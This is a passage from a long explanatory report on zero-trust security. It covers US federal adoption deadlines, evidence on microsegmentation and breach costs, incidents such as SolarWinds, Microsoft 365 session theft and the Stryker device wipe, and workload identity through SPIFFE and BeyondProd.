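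For years during the migration, some employees were on the new network while others remained on the old one. Google could have measured the effect of the change by comparing how often attackers compromised a computer in each group and how far they got from there. This would not have been a controlled experiment, because the computers with the simplest needs moved first. Choosing at random which of the ready computers moved first would have made the test fairer.

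## How widely has zero trust been adopted, and does it work?

Few organizations have Google's engineers or its freedom to rewrite its own software. The US government is a more typical case. It has ordered agencies of every size to adopt zero trust, and many of them run very old computers. Its auditors also publish their findings.

### The order to civilian agencies

In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. The order followed the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders entered several agencies through a tampered software update. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, calls zero trust a key component of the modernization required by the order.

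In January 2022, the White House budget office turned the order into specific goals in memorandum M-22-09. The draft, published as *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, gave agencies until 30 September 2024, the end of fiscal 2024. It sorted the goals into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. One goal, similar to Google's BeyondCorp project, required each agency to choose at least one internal application and let staff use it over the public internet.

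Agencies measure their progress with a maturity model from CISA, which defines four stages for each pillar: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. In the identity pillar, an agency at the traditional stage may still rely on passwords alone, while one at the optimal stage uses a second factor that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, and keeps checking users after login. The model helps an agency decide what to improve next, but it is less useful as an overall grade. If an agency is advanced in identity but traditional in networks, an intruder who gets past the login can explore a flat network. The stages are also based on which controls an agency has, not on whether those controls stop intruders.

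Around the 2024 deadline, Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* reported a lot of progress on identity, devices and networks, but many agencies still depended on old data centers and mainframes, with data that could be decades old. The White House's budget instructions for fiscal 2026 encouraged agencies to record the current and target maturity of their high-impact systems on CISA's model, according to Federal News Network's *A holistic approach to transitioning to a fully mature zero trust architecture*.

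Two years after the deadline, GAO examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. As of August 2026, five had followed all the guidance that GAO checked. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists them as the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Transportation and Labor, GSA, and the Social Security Administration. Its headline overstates the finding, because GAO judged the agencies' planning, and even these five may have a good deal left to install.

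Nearly all the agencies had a plan of some kind. NASA's was incomplete, and the Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it tracks its many component agencies against CISA's model. But according to Bracken, only 13 agencies had documented the maturity of all their most important systems. Six had done so in part, and three not at all.

Some of the gaps were basic. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish identifying the "actors" in their systems, the people and programs whose access the rules are supposed to govern. Officials blamed limited staffing and funding, among other things. Thirteen of the 17 agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

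The network and data pillars seem to be furthest behind. In a separate GAO audit of a CISA program that supplies agencies with monitoring tools, officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented the program's network security and data protection capabilities. Several said they lacked guidance. CISA has since published more guidance, including a guide for civilian agencies called "The Journey to Zero Trust", which Bordoloi (2026) reported in July.

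### The Defense Department's 2027 deadline

The Defense Department set itself a longer schedule and a more detailed list of activities. *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture* (Lopez, 2022) announced the department's strategy in November 2022, with a five-year plan to contain intruders as well as keep them out. The department lists 152 activities for its ordinary computer systems. The first 91 make up the minimum, called the "target level", and the other 61 make up the "advanced level".

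The Pentagon later drew up a different list of requirements for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power and water supplies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) gives the number of requirements on each list. *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a set of slides by Resnick (2025), the head of the department's zero-trust office, gives the deadlines.

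| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT, unclassified and secret | 91, by the end of fiscal 2027 | 61 more, by fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | 84, by fiscal 2030 (provisional) | 21 more, by fiscal 2033 (provisional) |

Operational technology needs its own list because the usual responses can do harm. If a utility cuts off a suspicious sensor that helps control the water supply, it may cause the outage the attacker wanted. DefenseScoop quotes Resnick calling this "a denial of service on yourself".

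The Department of Defense's first zero trust deadline is 30 September 2027, as the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* confirms. In February 2025, 27 months after releasing its strategy and 31 months before the deadline, the Department of Defense had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities across its 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). At that pace, it would reach about 30 percent by the deadline. That projection is probably too low, since much of the early work was planning and half-finished activities may not count, but the department still had 86 percent of the activities to complete in just over half the total time.

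Two audits found that some of the planning was unfinished too. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (April 2025) reported on 11 of the 45 plans that parts of the department had to submit. Seven were complete, three lacked required elements, and the Defense Legal Services Agency had not submitted one. One explanation was that officials first had to identify all their equipment, a problem much like the one civilian agencies had. In its yearly review of 24 large business systems, GAO found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

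By September 2025 the department was telling its components that it was "time to buy". Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025) reports that Resnick thought they would need every remaining month to wait for deliveries, build the systems, write policies and move their users and data. In early 2026 the chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said that not everybody had moved at the same rate as her agency, MeriTalk reported.

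In early 2026, the National Security Agency published step-by-step guidelines for adopting zero trust. According to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026), they divide the target-level activities into three phases: Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two. For each activity, they list its prerequisites and what it makes possible, so an organization can start from whatever it already has. Brian Soby of AppOmni, who had criticized zero-trust plans for leaving out rented applications, told ITPro in *What security teams need to know* that the guidelines get a lot right because they go beyond checking a user once and trusting that user afterwards.

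The deadline was still in place in November 2026. That month, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the department's networks and their defense, gave a talk about the next difficulty, finding people who can operate the zero trust systems. They have to configure the firewalls, enforcement points and network segments, then change them as units move and share data. In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, Harper (2026) quotes Stanton as saying that handing all this to a military command without training and expecting it to work "is a dream".

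A few days later, Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported a break-in that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, wrote that experts took it as a sign that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state". They may be right, but the breach is weak evidence of whether zero trust works until investigators establish which of the 91 activities Cloud One had completed and whether the intruders got past any of them.

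Other governments have relied more on advice. In 2021, Britain's NCSC published eight design principles. The first is to know your users, devices, services and data, and another is to trust no network, even your own. Organizations can apply the principles as they see fit, with no deadline or set number of activities to complete.

### How much of an organization it covers

An organization can truthfully say it has adopted zero trust after putting only a few cloud applications behind a new login system. Surveys that ask only about adoption therefore give much higher figures than those that ask how much is covered.

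The most recent figures, which concern AI, come from an undated survey of 275 IT and security leaders in federal civilian and defense agencies, presented in Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*. Nearly all agreed that zero trust should govern AI like any other identity, but only 11 percent had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust systems. Only 13 percent said they enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, laptops and other devices, and cloud services. The true figure may be lower, because respondents were assessing their own organizations and couldn't report unprotected systems they didn't know about.

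An older survey by the research firm Gartner, announced in April 2024, is useful mainly as history. It found that 63 percent of organizations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. For most of them, Gartner said, the strategy covered half or less of their systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less. The risk figure is the respondents' or Gartner's judgement, since nobody measured the risk before and after.

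### What microsegmentation did to two networks

The most convincing evidence on whether zero trust works would come from comparing similar organizations with and without it that face the same attackers. CISA's red team did part of this in 2026, when it used the same methods against two organizations, but the published comparison covered how quickly their staff responded. The other studies measure something narrower.

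In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) studied the configurations of two real networks, one at a university and one at a life-care organization. They compared the microsegmentation rules in place with a completely flat network.

| | University | Life-care organization |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
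| Permitted connections, divided network | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Reduction in permitted connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Average steps from one machine to another (flat network: 1) | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Reduction in pairs of machines linked by any route | 5.6% | 27.3% |

The last row matters most for lateral movement. An intruder who took over every machine along the way could still reach, on average, about 283 of the university's 300 machines and 173 of the other organization's 238, though usually in two steps instead of one. Reach remained high because of a small number of highly connected management servers, such as those for logins and backups. The university gained less because it had more of these servers.

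Real intruders can't take over every machine, so Basta and colleagues also used a scan of the university's software flaws to model which attacks were possible. The number of shortest attack routes fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455. But 265 of the original 359 two-step routes remained, so the easiest attacks still took only two steps. Based on the routes and the severity of the flaws, the modeled risk that an attacker would compromise a given machine fell by an average of 20 percent. For one machine, it fell from 0.8 to 0.64.

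The paper's abstract highlights improvements of 60 to 90 percent, but those figures describe connections and routes. The 20 percent figure is a better measure of how much safer the university became. Dividing the network did not repair any software, so an attacker who could still reach a flawed machine could exploit it as before.

Even the 20 percent may be generous, because the study assumed a flat network in which each machine might accept connections on all 65,535 ports, and most real networks already have some internal restrictions. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, which sells microsegmentation. To the study's credit, it did report the 5.6 percent.

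### Experiments, models and laboratory builds

Microsegmentation usually applies the same rules to every program on a computer, so a malicious program can use all the connections that the computer's owner needs. In *Breaking Ambient Trust*, Bajaber, Ji and Gao (2026) tested a way to close this gap. In their example, a firewall lets Alice, an administrator, reach a sensitive server but blocks Bob. Bob sends Alice an infected email and uses it to run a program on her machine. The firewall lets the program's traffic through because it looks like Alice's.

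Their system, NetZone, works as follows:

1. When a user logs in, NetZone looks up which machines that user may reach and attaches this list to each of the user's running programs.
2. Whenever a program opens a connection, the operating system adds the list to the outgoing packets.
3. The receiving computer attaches the same list to whatever the connection starts there, so the program that Bob launches on Alice's machine still carries Bob's list.
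4. A network switch in front of the server reads the list and drops the packets, because Bob may not reach the server.

NetZone stopped all seven attacks that Bajaber and colleagues tried, and checking the list delayed traffic by only 140 billionths of a second. Because the attacks were real, this is in one respect better evidence than a model. But the test network had three machines, the inventors chose the attacks, and they studied large networks only in simulation. The method also needs programmable switches and an operating system that the attacker has not altered. If Bob logged in from the start with Alice's stolen password, he would presumably get her list.

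Models of larger networks depend on what the modeller puts in. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) assigns each connection a probability that ransomware can cross it. It multiplies the probabilities along a route and then combines the routes. Suppose that two separate routes lead to a server, each with two steps, and that ransomware has a 50 percent chance of crossing each step. Each route then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

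*1 − (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.44*

If the administrators close one route, the chance falls to 0.25. In the paper, restricting remote-login services reduced the spread, which agrees with official advice. A calculation like this can help a company choose which connections to close first, but it doesn't measure how often ransomware really crosses them. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) applies a related method to small and medium-sized businesses. It starts from records of real attacks and accounts for these firms' tight budgets and staff shortages, but it also relies on a simulation to estimate the benefit of zero trust.

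NIST's laboratory builds tested whether an organization can buy the parts of a zero trust system and make them work together. Borchert and colleagues demonstrated their example systems handling requests from an employee, a partner organization's employee, a guest with no account, and one service calling another. Some demonstrations also tested whether access changed when the system's confidence level for a user or device changed.

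The builds show that commercial products can do what the 2020 guide describes, at least in a laboratory with the vendors' own engineers helping. An agency with few administrators may find it harder. The guide also says that organizations are adopting zero trust "because of" its effectiveness against internal and external threats, but demonstrating that a system handles ordinary requests correctly does not test how well it resists an attacker.

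### Breach costs and vendors' figures

The claim that zero trust saves money rests largely on figures from companies that sell it. The best-known figures come from IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches. The 2021 report put the average cost of a breach at $5.04 million for organizations without zero trust and $3.28 million for those with a mature version, a difference of $1.76 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 537 organizations, but IBM sponsored the work and sells zero-trust products and services.

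The main weakness is self-selection. Organizations that adopt zero trust early tend to spend more on security in general, and the other spending may be what makes their breaches cheaper. Invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose that a breach costs a well-funded company $3 million and a poorly funded one $5 million, and that zero trust makes no difference to either. If 80 percent of the companies with zero trust are well funded, their average is

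*0.8 × $3 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $3.4 million*

If only 20 percent of the companies without zero trust are well funded, the average breach in that group costs $4.6 million in this example, compared with $3.4 million for companies with zero trust. Zero trust seems to save $1.2 million per breach, but it actually saves nothing here because the difference comes from funding. A fairer comparison would match companies by size, industry and security budget.

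IBM's sample also included only organizations that had suffered a breach. Because it left out companies that had avoided one all year, the figures can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches, which is what most buyers are paying for.

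## How can a zero-trust system still be defeated or do harm?

A company that stops trusting its internal network has to rely more on the systems and people that control access. An attacker who can't get from an office printer to the payroll database has good reason to target those systems and people instead.

| What the company relies on | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|
| Identity provider (the service that logs people in and vouches for them to other systems) | The ability to pose as any employee |
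| Policy engine and policy administrator | Approval for any request |
| Device-management software and its supplier | False reports about laptops, or control of the laptops themselves |
| The people who write the rules | A rule that lets him in |

The main argument for relying on a few such systems is that they are easier to guard than a thousand desktop machines. But a failure in one of them can affect the whole company at once.

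### Threats to the access decision

Rose and colleagues devote a chapter of the NIST guide to threats against the architecture. They warn that outsiders could take over the policy administrator, and that staff who can edit the policy engine's rules could make an unapproved change or a mistake that stops other people from working.

Mistakes in the other direction let attackers in, because a policy engine enforces its rules even when they are faulty. *No (Bad) CAP*, a report by the security company Huntress, describes a June 2026 campaign in which an attacker made more than 81 million login attempts in two weeks and got into at least 78 Microsoft accounts. Many of the affected organizations had rules that set conditions for logging in, but the attacker's techniques exploited gaps in them.

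The tool for editing access rules is also a valuable target for attackers, because it shows which accounts can open which resources. An intruder can also use stored traffic logs to map the network. Rose and colleagues say both should have the strictest access rules and be open only to dedicated administrator accounts.

An attacker who can't get into a zero-trust system may still be able to keep legitimate users out. No connection opens without the policy administrator, so flooding it or the enforcement points with traffic can halt work across the organization. Blocking the route from one branch office or remote employee cuts off just those users. A cloud provider can also take the policy engine offline by accident. Rose and colleagues recommend running copies in several places but concede that this doesn't remove the risk.

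They add that VPNs have the same weakness. That is true, but when a traditional company's VPN fails, people in the office can usually carry on. Under zero trust, they may have to stop too. Suppose that every request needs an identity provider, a policy engine, a device inventory and a gateway, and that each works 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently and have no backups, all four work together

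*0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 percent*

of the time. That means about 35 hours of interruption a year, compared with 9 for a single component. The designer also has to decide what happens during an outage. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would refuse every request, which could keep a doctor from a patient's records. An emergency route around the checks solves this, but attackers can look for it as well.

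Stolen credentials remain useful for whatever the account is allowed to do. Attackers therefore look for accounts that already have the access they want. To a thief, an account that can approve payments may be as valuable as an administrator's. An attacker who has a personnel officer's login and laptop may be able to open the employee database just as the officer can.

Encryption can hide what an intruder does. Rose and colleagues suggest using machine learning to classify encrypted traffic as valid or possibly malicious based on its visible features, such as source and destination. The result is only a guess, and an intruder can imitate ordinary traffic, as the thieves at Target did by sending data during working hours. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to CISA to ask why EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion-detection system at the edge of agency networks, had missed the SolarWinds intrusion. In its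 reply, CISA (2021) admitted that the growing use of encryption had left part of EINSTEIN unable to give it the visibility it needed.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor and manage their networks. The intrusion that came to light in December 2020 went roughly as follows:

1. Intruders got into the service that delivered Orion's updates and used it to distribute malware. Nearly 18,000 organizations were potentially exposed.
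2. The malware lay dormant for a time to avoid detection, then contacted an outside server for instructions.
3. At a much smaller number of organizations, the intruders activated this back door and moved into the network.
4. They used their privileges there to abuse the systems that vouch for users. In the worst cases they forged login tokens.
5. They read and copied email and other data, both on the victims' own networks and in Microsoft's cloud.

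Customers installed the update because it came from their supplier through the usual channel, so the first step needed no stolen password. A program that manages a network has to reach much of it.

The forgery in the fourth step exploits federation, a common arrangement in which a cloud service relies on a company's own login server. When a payroll clerk logs in with her password and a phone code, the server issues a token in a format called SAML and signs it with a secret key. The token identifies her and can state how she logged in. The cloud service never sees the login. It checks the token's signature and expiry time, then lets her in.

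An intruder who copies the secret key can write a token for any employee, state in it that she used a second factor, and give it a genuine signature. Changing her password doesn't help, because the intruder never used it, so the company has to replace the key. The company relies on this one key to authenticate everybody, whereas a secret key in Cheswick's 1990 login test authenticated only one user.

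A forged token passes every check that relies on the login server, but an independent check might still stop it. In Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021), Alex Weinert, the company's head of identity security, wrote that these attacks progressed because users had excessive permissions and the victims lacked restrictions on devices and networks. If the email service had also required a certificate from a managed laptop, the forger would have needed one too. That protection is weaker if the same administrators control both logins and device records, since an intruder with their privileges could try to register his own device.

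### Which measures would have helped

The strongest evidence supports a simple defense, which is to block a server's outgoing connections. SolarWinds's chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers didn't need to connect to unknown machines on the internet, and CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all their outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware. CISA had seen victim networks set up this way, where the malware tried to connect and failed, and the intruders got no further. This is more convincing than most claims about zero trust because these organizations had received the same malicious update as the other victims.

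It is also the kind of firewall rule that administrators could have written in 1994, though it applies to a single server. CISA cautioned that some agencies can't block so much traffic and that the measure doesn't work against every intrusion. Experts told SC Media that blocking alone would not have kept the intruders out. For instance, a company that allowed connections only to the supplier's own site would still have depended on the supplier.

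Narrower privileges seem to have limited the damage. Microsoft found that the attackers had used roles with more permissions than the work required, and abandoned accounts that should have had none. Customers whose administrators worked from specially protected computers kept key resources safe even after the intruders had entered the network. Weinert did not say how many such customers there were, and Microsoft sells the products he recommended.

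The evidence on monitoring is contradictory. Weinert called the analysis of anomalies "key to detecting this complex attack", while CISA knew of no agency or company whose anomaly detection would have caught or prevented it. Both may be partly right. Nobody had recognized the attack in EINSTEIN's traffic records at first, but once investigators knew what to look for, CISA used those records to help find agencies that might have been compromised.

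A second factor would not have stopped a forged token or a malicious update, but it would have helped against another part of the campaign, in which attackers guessed or stole ordinary passwords and used suppliers' accounts that had no second factor. Weinert put a second factor first among his recommendations, claiming that it makes an account more than 99.9 percent less likely to be compromised.

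He also advised companies to replace their own login servers with Microsoft's cloud service, which leaves fewer parts for them to maintain and for attackers to exploit. This is probably good advice for a small IT department. But it means trusting Microsoft instead, and customers can't inspect how Microsoft protects its keys.

Attacks through suppliers continue. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes one through the software company ConnectWise, in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and then abused applications' credentials.

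### Ninety-seven stolen sessions

Stealing a session after the user has logged in is easier than forging a token. Between 14 July and 22 September 2026, an attacker broke into Microsoft 365 email accounts at 79 organizations by stealing sessions. *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, 2026) describes the campaign, drawing on Huntress's research.

An employee follows a link to a fake sign-in page. A relay behind the page shows her Microsoft's real login page and request for a code, and forwards her answers to Microsoft. Microsoft receives the correct password and code and issues a session token, which the relay keeps. The attacker can then use the token from his own server without being asked for a code, because the employee has already supplied it.

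The attacker replayed stolen tokens in bulk, failing more than 200,000 times and signing in successfully 497 times, or about once for every 400 failures. He compromised 97 accounts at 79 organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026). In one case on 21 July, he was using the session 12 minutes after the victim was asked for a code, and on 22 September it took him four minutes.

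To keep his access, he then removed the victim's second factor at 19 organizations and registered a new one within three hours. He also added at least 48 fake computers to the victims' device directories. He used hidden mail rules to keep the mailbox owners from noticing. From one mailbox, he wrote to an outside accountant about payroll, then set a rule that hid all the accountant's mail from the owner.

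Three defenses would have made this harder, though each has a gap:

- **A hardware key or passkey.** These sign the login together with the web address of the page, so a signature made for a fake page is useless at the real one. But some of the tokens came from victims who had been tricked into entering the attacker's code on Microsoft's own page, where the address is correct. Attackers have also turned the remedy into bait, as Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026), in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*, reported in September.
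- **A managed device.** Google's proxy would have refused a rented server that had no company certificate. A rule that asks only whether a computer is in the directory is much weaker, because the attacker can add one.
- **Short sessions.** In another campaign that Microsoft studied, attackers lost access when their tokens expired or a policy blocked them, except at a smaller number of accounts where they had changed the password or second factor. On 21 July, the attacker registered his own authenticator app within 51 minutes of taking over the session. A half-hour limit might have stopped him, but he could have registered the app sooner.

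The shared weakness was that a session was enough to register a new factor or device. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) reported the same step in January, in attacks that began with phone calls to employees. A company can require stronger proof, such as an existing hardware key or a visit to the help desk, for registration than for reading email. People who lose their phones will then wait longer to get back to work.

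### Control of every laptop

A zero-trust system gets information about the condition of laptops from management software, which can often change or erase them too. On 11 March 2026, attackers used this kind of software against Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they abused the company's Microsoft Intune system to wipe data from thousands of devices. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility.

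Healthcare Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing were down for weeks, until early April. Some patients waiting for custom-made implants had their operations postponed. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) first reported no malware, then corrected this on 23 March. The attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but it could not spread. The wiping apparently didn't need malware. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* describes it as a built-in function that companies normally use on lost or stolen devices.

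A week after the attack, CISA (2026) advised organizations to give each administrator only the permissions the job needs, to use logins that resist phishing, and to require a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as wiping devices. The last measure follows the Jericho Forum's rule that no one person should hold all the keys. An attacker would then have to take over two accounts, unless the first allowed him to create the second.

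### Older systems, cost and the label

Some equipment can't take part in zero trust. An old hospital scanner, for example, may be unable to present a certificate or install a security update. CISA's letter to Wyden listed outdated systems among the barriers to modern security. The usual response is to put a gateway in front of such equipment and replace it over time. Rose and colleagues expect perimeters and zero trust to run side by side for a while. The gateway protects the scanner from most of the network, but not from another old machine behind the same gateway.

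The work is also expensive, partly because every organization has to design its own system. Cyber Security News quotes Alper Kerman, a co-author of NIST's 2025 guide, calling zero trust "a custom build". The parts often come from different companies and lack a common standard for exchanging data. A customer that wants to leave a supplier because of a security problem may first have to replace several products or translate all its access rules into another format.

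Proponents reply that most organizations already have some of the parts and can start with their most important applications. That spreads out the cost but may not reduce it.

Login prompts take up employees' time. At a company with 10,000 employees, one extra minute of prompts per person each day adds up to about 167 working hours, or the daily work of 21 people. BeyondCorp's small share of Google's support issues suggests that good design can limit the disruption. Frequent prompts can also weaken security, because people who type in codes all day are less likely to notice when one request is fake.

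Critics object that vendors call whatever they sell "zero trust". Weinert responded in an interview with SC Media that the principles are sound but that security chiefs often define their scope too narrowly, for instance by leaving out suppliers. He has a point about SolarWinds, but if we explain every breach by saying the victim didn't apply zero trust widely enough, no breach can count as evidence against it. A vendor could make a testable claim by stating in advance which attacks its product should stop, and under what conditions.

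### Mistrust and blame

Zero trust may also do harm when it works as designed. The Jericho Forum had criticized outdated thinking among security professionals, but Spencer and Pizio argue that the new name, "zero trust", directed suspicion at users instead. If security means mistrust, they argue, security teams and other staff inevitably become adversaries.

This fits badly with safety science, the study of how organizations prevent accidents. Its researchers advise against blaming individuals for errors, because people who expect blame tend to hide what went wrong. Spencer and Pizio apply this idea to security in *De-perimeterising Zero Trust* (2024), an opinion piece for policymakers. Preventing an incident can depend on employees admitting that they couldn't follow the official procedure. Spencer and Pizio fear that surveillance and suspicion will discourage such admissions and damage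 valuable working relationships.

This could matter in attacks like the stolen Microsoft sessions, where the attacker needs only minutes to register his own phone. If an employee realizes that she has typed her code into a fake page and calls the security team at once, the team can cancel the session before he does. But she may say nothing if she is afraid of being disciplined.

Kindervag's reply, from 2010, is that "zero trust" refers to packets, not people. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Spencer and Pizio quote his first report as suggesting that people who know they are being monitored will be less tempted to misbehave, which is plainly about employees.

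A better reply is that zero trust can reduce blame. When one careless click can expose the whole company, managers have a strong reason to look for the person who clicked. A system built to contain mistakes gives them less reason to punish anyone. Much depends on how the company uses its logs. A log of unusual activity can help clear an employee whose account an intruder used, but it can also get another employee questioned for doing her job.

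Spencer and Pizio used documents and interviews with four founders of the Jericho Forum. These are good evidence of how the language of security changed, but they don't show how employees behave under zero trust. A more direct test would compare how often staff report their own mistakes before and after a company introduces closer monitoring.

They don't propose going back to the perimeter. They want security teams to start by asking what is valuable to the organization, as Measham did with the banknotes, and to count trust between colleagues as part of the answer. They also suggest using more decoys, such as a fake payroll file that no employee needs for work. Anyone who opens it is more likely to be an intruder, so the security team can watch the file closely and leave most employees alone. The company would still need access checks, because a decoy doesn't control who can open the real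 payroll.

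## How do software services and machines prove who they are?

When a customer pays in an online shop, the website passes the order to a program that may call others to check the stock, charge the card and arrange delivery. Each call crosses a network, and the program receiving it has to decide whether to answer. If an attacker takes over the delivery program, a zero-trust design should stop the attacker from using it to charge cards.

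Programs like these, called services, are the first test of whether zero trust works without a human user, because the usual ways of checking a person don't suit them. A service can't type in a code from a phone, and it may run in thousands of short-lived copies. Google Cloud reports that Google starts several billion containers, which are sealed packages for running programs, every week. Even two billion a week would be more than 3,000 every second, too many for anyone to set up accounts by hand.

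A network address doesn't identify a service either. Services keep moving between machines, as Chandramouli and Butcher (2023) point out in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, a companion to NIST's 2020 guide. Other equipment also relays their traffic, so the receiving service may never see the caller's real address.

For a long time, programs usually proved who they were with a password or key stored in a file, either with their settings or in their code. Anyone who can read the file can use the password or key from anywhere. Changing it means updating every copy of the program without interrupting its work, so people put it off. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, which covers a 2026 survey by the training company SANS, reports that organizations leave powerful keys unchanged for months or years.

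### How many non-human identities there are

Security companies call the accounts and credentials of programs and devices "non-human identities" or "machine identities." Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of 2,930 security leaders, found an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, the highest of several estimates from 2026. Another vendor, Veza, puts the ratio at 17 to 1, according to Teiss' *When your most privileged users aren't people*.

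Both vendors sell identity security, so a large number helps their business. Security Point Break's *the identity industry found a better customer* (2026) adds estimates of 80 to 1 from the consultancy KPMG and 25–50 to 1 from an industry conference, and argues that estimates this far apart are not measurements. They probably differ partly because of definitions, since a service with a thousand copies could count as one identity or as a thousand. The survey answers may also be rough guesses. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that the companies Palo Alto Networks surveyed expected their human identities to grow by 56 percent in a year, which very few workforces do. Programs greatly outnumber people in all of these estimates, but the actual ratio remains uncertain.

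### How a program gets an identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that replaces stored passwords with workload identities. A workload identity belongs to a running program, not to the machine it runs on or the person who started it. SPIFFE is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that looks after shared software for cloud systems.

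SPIFFE defines a workload as a piece of software set up for a single purpose, however many copies are running. Its name consists of a trust domain and a path, such as "billing/payments" in the domain of a company called Acme. All the workloads in a trust domain rely on the same signing authority. Acme would be safer putting its test systems in a separate domain, so that a certificate from a loosely secured test system doesn't work on the live ones.

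A workload proves its name with a certificate, which contains the name, a public key and the authority's signature. The workload also holds the matching private key. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, issues certificates on a machine rented from Amazon. A central server signs them, and a helper program on each machine hands them out.

1. An administrator registers the payments workload with the server. The entry lists the properties a program must have to receive that name, such as running under a certain user account.
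2. The helper starts up and sends the server an identity document that Amazon has issued for the machine. The server confirms with Amazon that the document is valid, then gives the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The server sends the helper the entries for workloads that may run on that machine, and signs certificates for them.
4. The payments program starts and requests its identity from the helper. It doesn't present a password.
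5. The helper finds out from the operating system which program is calling, and looks up its user account, file location or other properties.
6. If these match the entry, the helper hands over the certificate and private key. It also supplies the certificates that payments needs to check other workloads.
7. The certificate soon expires, and payments collects a new one automatically.

### The first secret

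A company can move its passwords from files into a secure central store, but each program then needs a password to open the store, and someone has to put that password somewhere. SPIRE addresses this with attestation, which means getting evidence about what is running from a source other than the program itself. The evidence is signed where possible. In Amazon's cloud, Amazon provides the evidence about the machine and the operating system provides the evidence about the program, so the program doesn't need a secret to start with.

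The company still has to trust whoever vouches for a workload. An attacker who controls a machine's operating system can claim to be any workload registered for that machine, but not workloads registered only for other machines, because the helper on that machine never receives their entries.

Some companies run their own machines, so they have no cloud provider to vouch for them. A machine with a security chip can prove its identity with a key in the chip. Otherwise, the administrator may have to give the helper a "join token", a password that expires as soon as the helper uses it. The token is again a first secret, but a thief has little time to exploit it.

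How much the certificate proves also depends on the registration entry. If the entry specifies only a user account and a file location, a tampered program running under that account from that location gets a genuine certificate.

### Checking both ends of a connection

When a browser opens a secure web page, the site presents a certificate and the browser checks it. The browser usually presents no certificate, and the site identifies the user by her password. TLS is the standard that encrypts this traffic, and in mutual TLS both ends present certificates.

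Suppose Acme's orders service connects to payments. Payments sends its certificate, and orders checks that the right authority signed it, that it is still valid, and that it names payments. Payments also uses its private key to sign data unique to this connection. Orders then proves its identity in the same way, and the two services encrypt everything that follows.

An eavesdropper who copies a certificate can't use it to impersonate its owner, because the private key never crosses the network. Cheswick's 1990 login test, which used a calculator-sized device, relied on the same principle. Checking in both directions also protects the caller, since an attacker might otherwise pose as the payments service and collect the card numbers that the orders service sends.

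SPIFFE also allows tokens instead of certificates, for example when equipment between services has to decrypt the traffic. Its documentation advises using certificates whenever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can present it as their own.

### What BeyondProd adds

Google applied similar ideas to its own services under the name BeyondProd (covered in SiliconANGLE's *Google unveils BeyondProd framework for implementing cloud-native security*, December 2019). Kaczorowski and Baker's paper *BeyondProd* presents it as doing for services what BeyondCorp, another Google system, does for employees. BeyondProd's main addition is a check on where the code came from.

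When one of Google's machines starts up, it verifies the signatures on its built-in software and operating system, using a security chip if it has one. The machine can decrypt its own credential only if this check succeeds, and it needs that credential to receive identities for any services. Before allowing a service to run, Google also checks that a second engineer reviewed its code and that the company's official build system produced the program.

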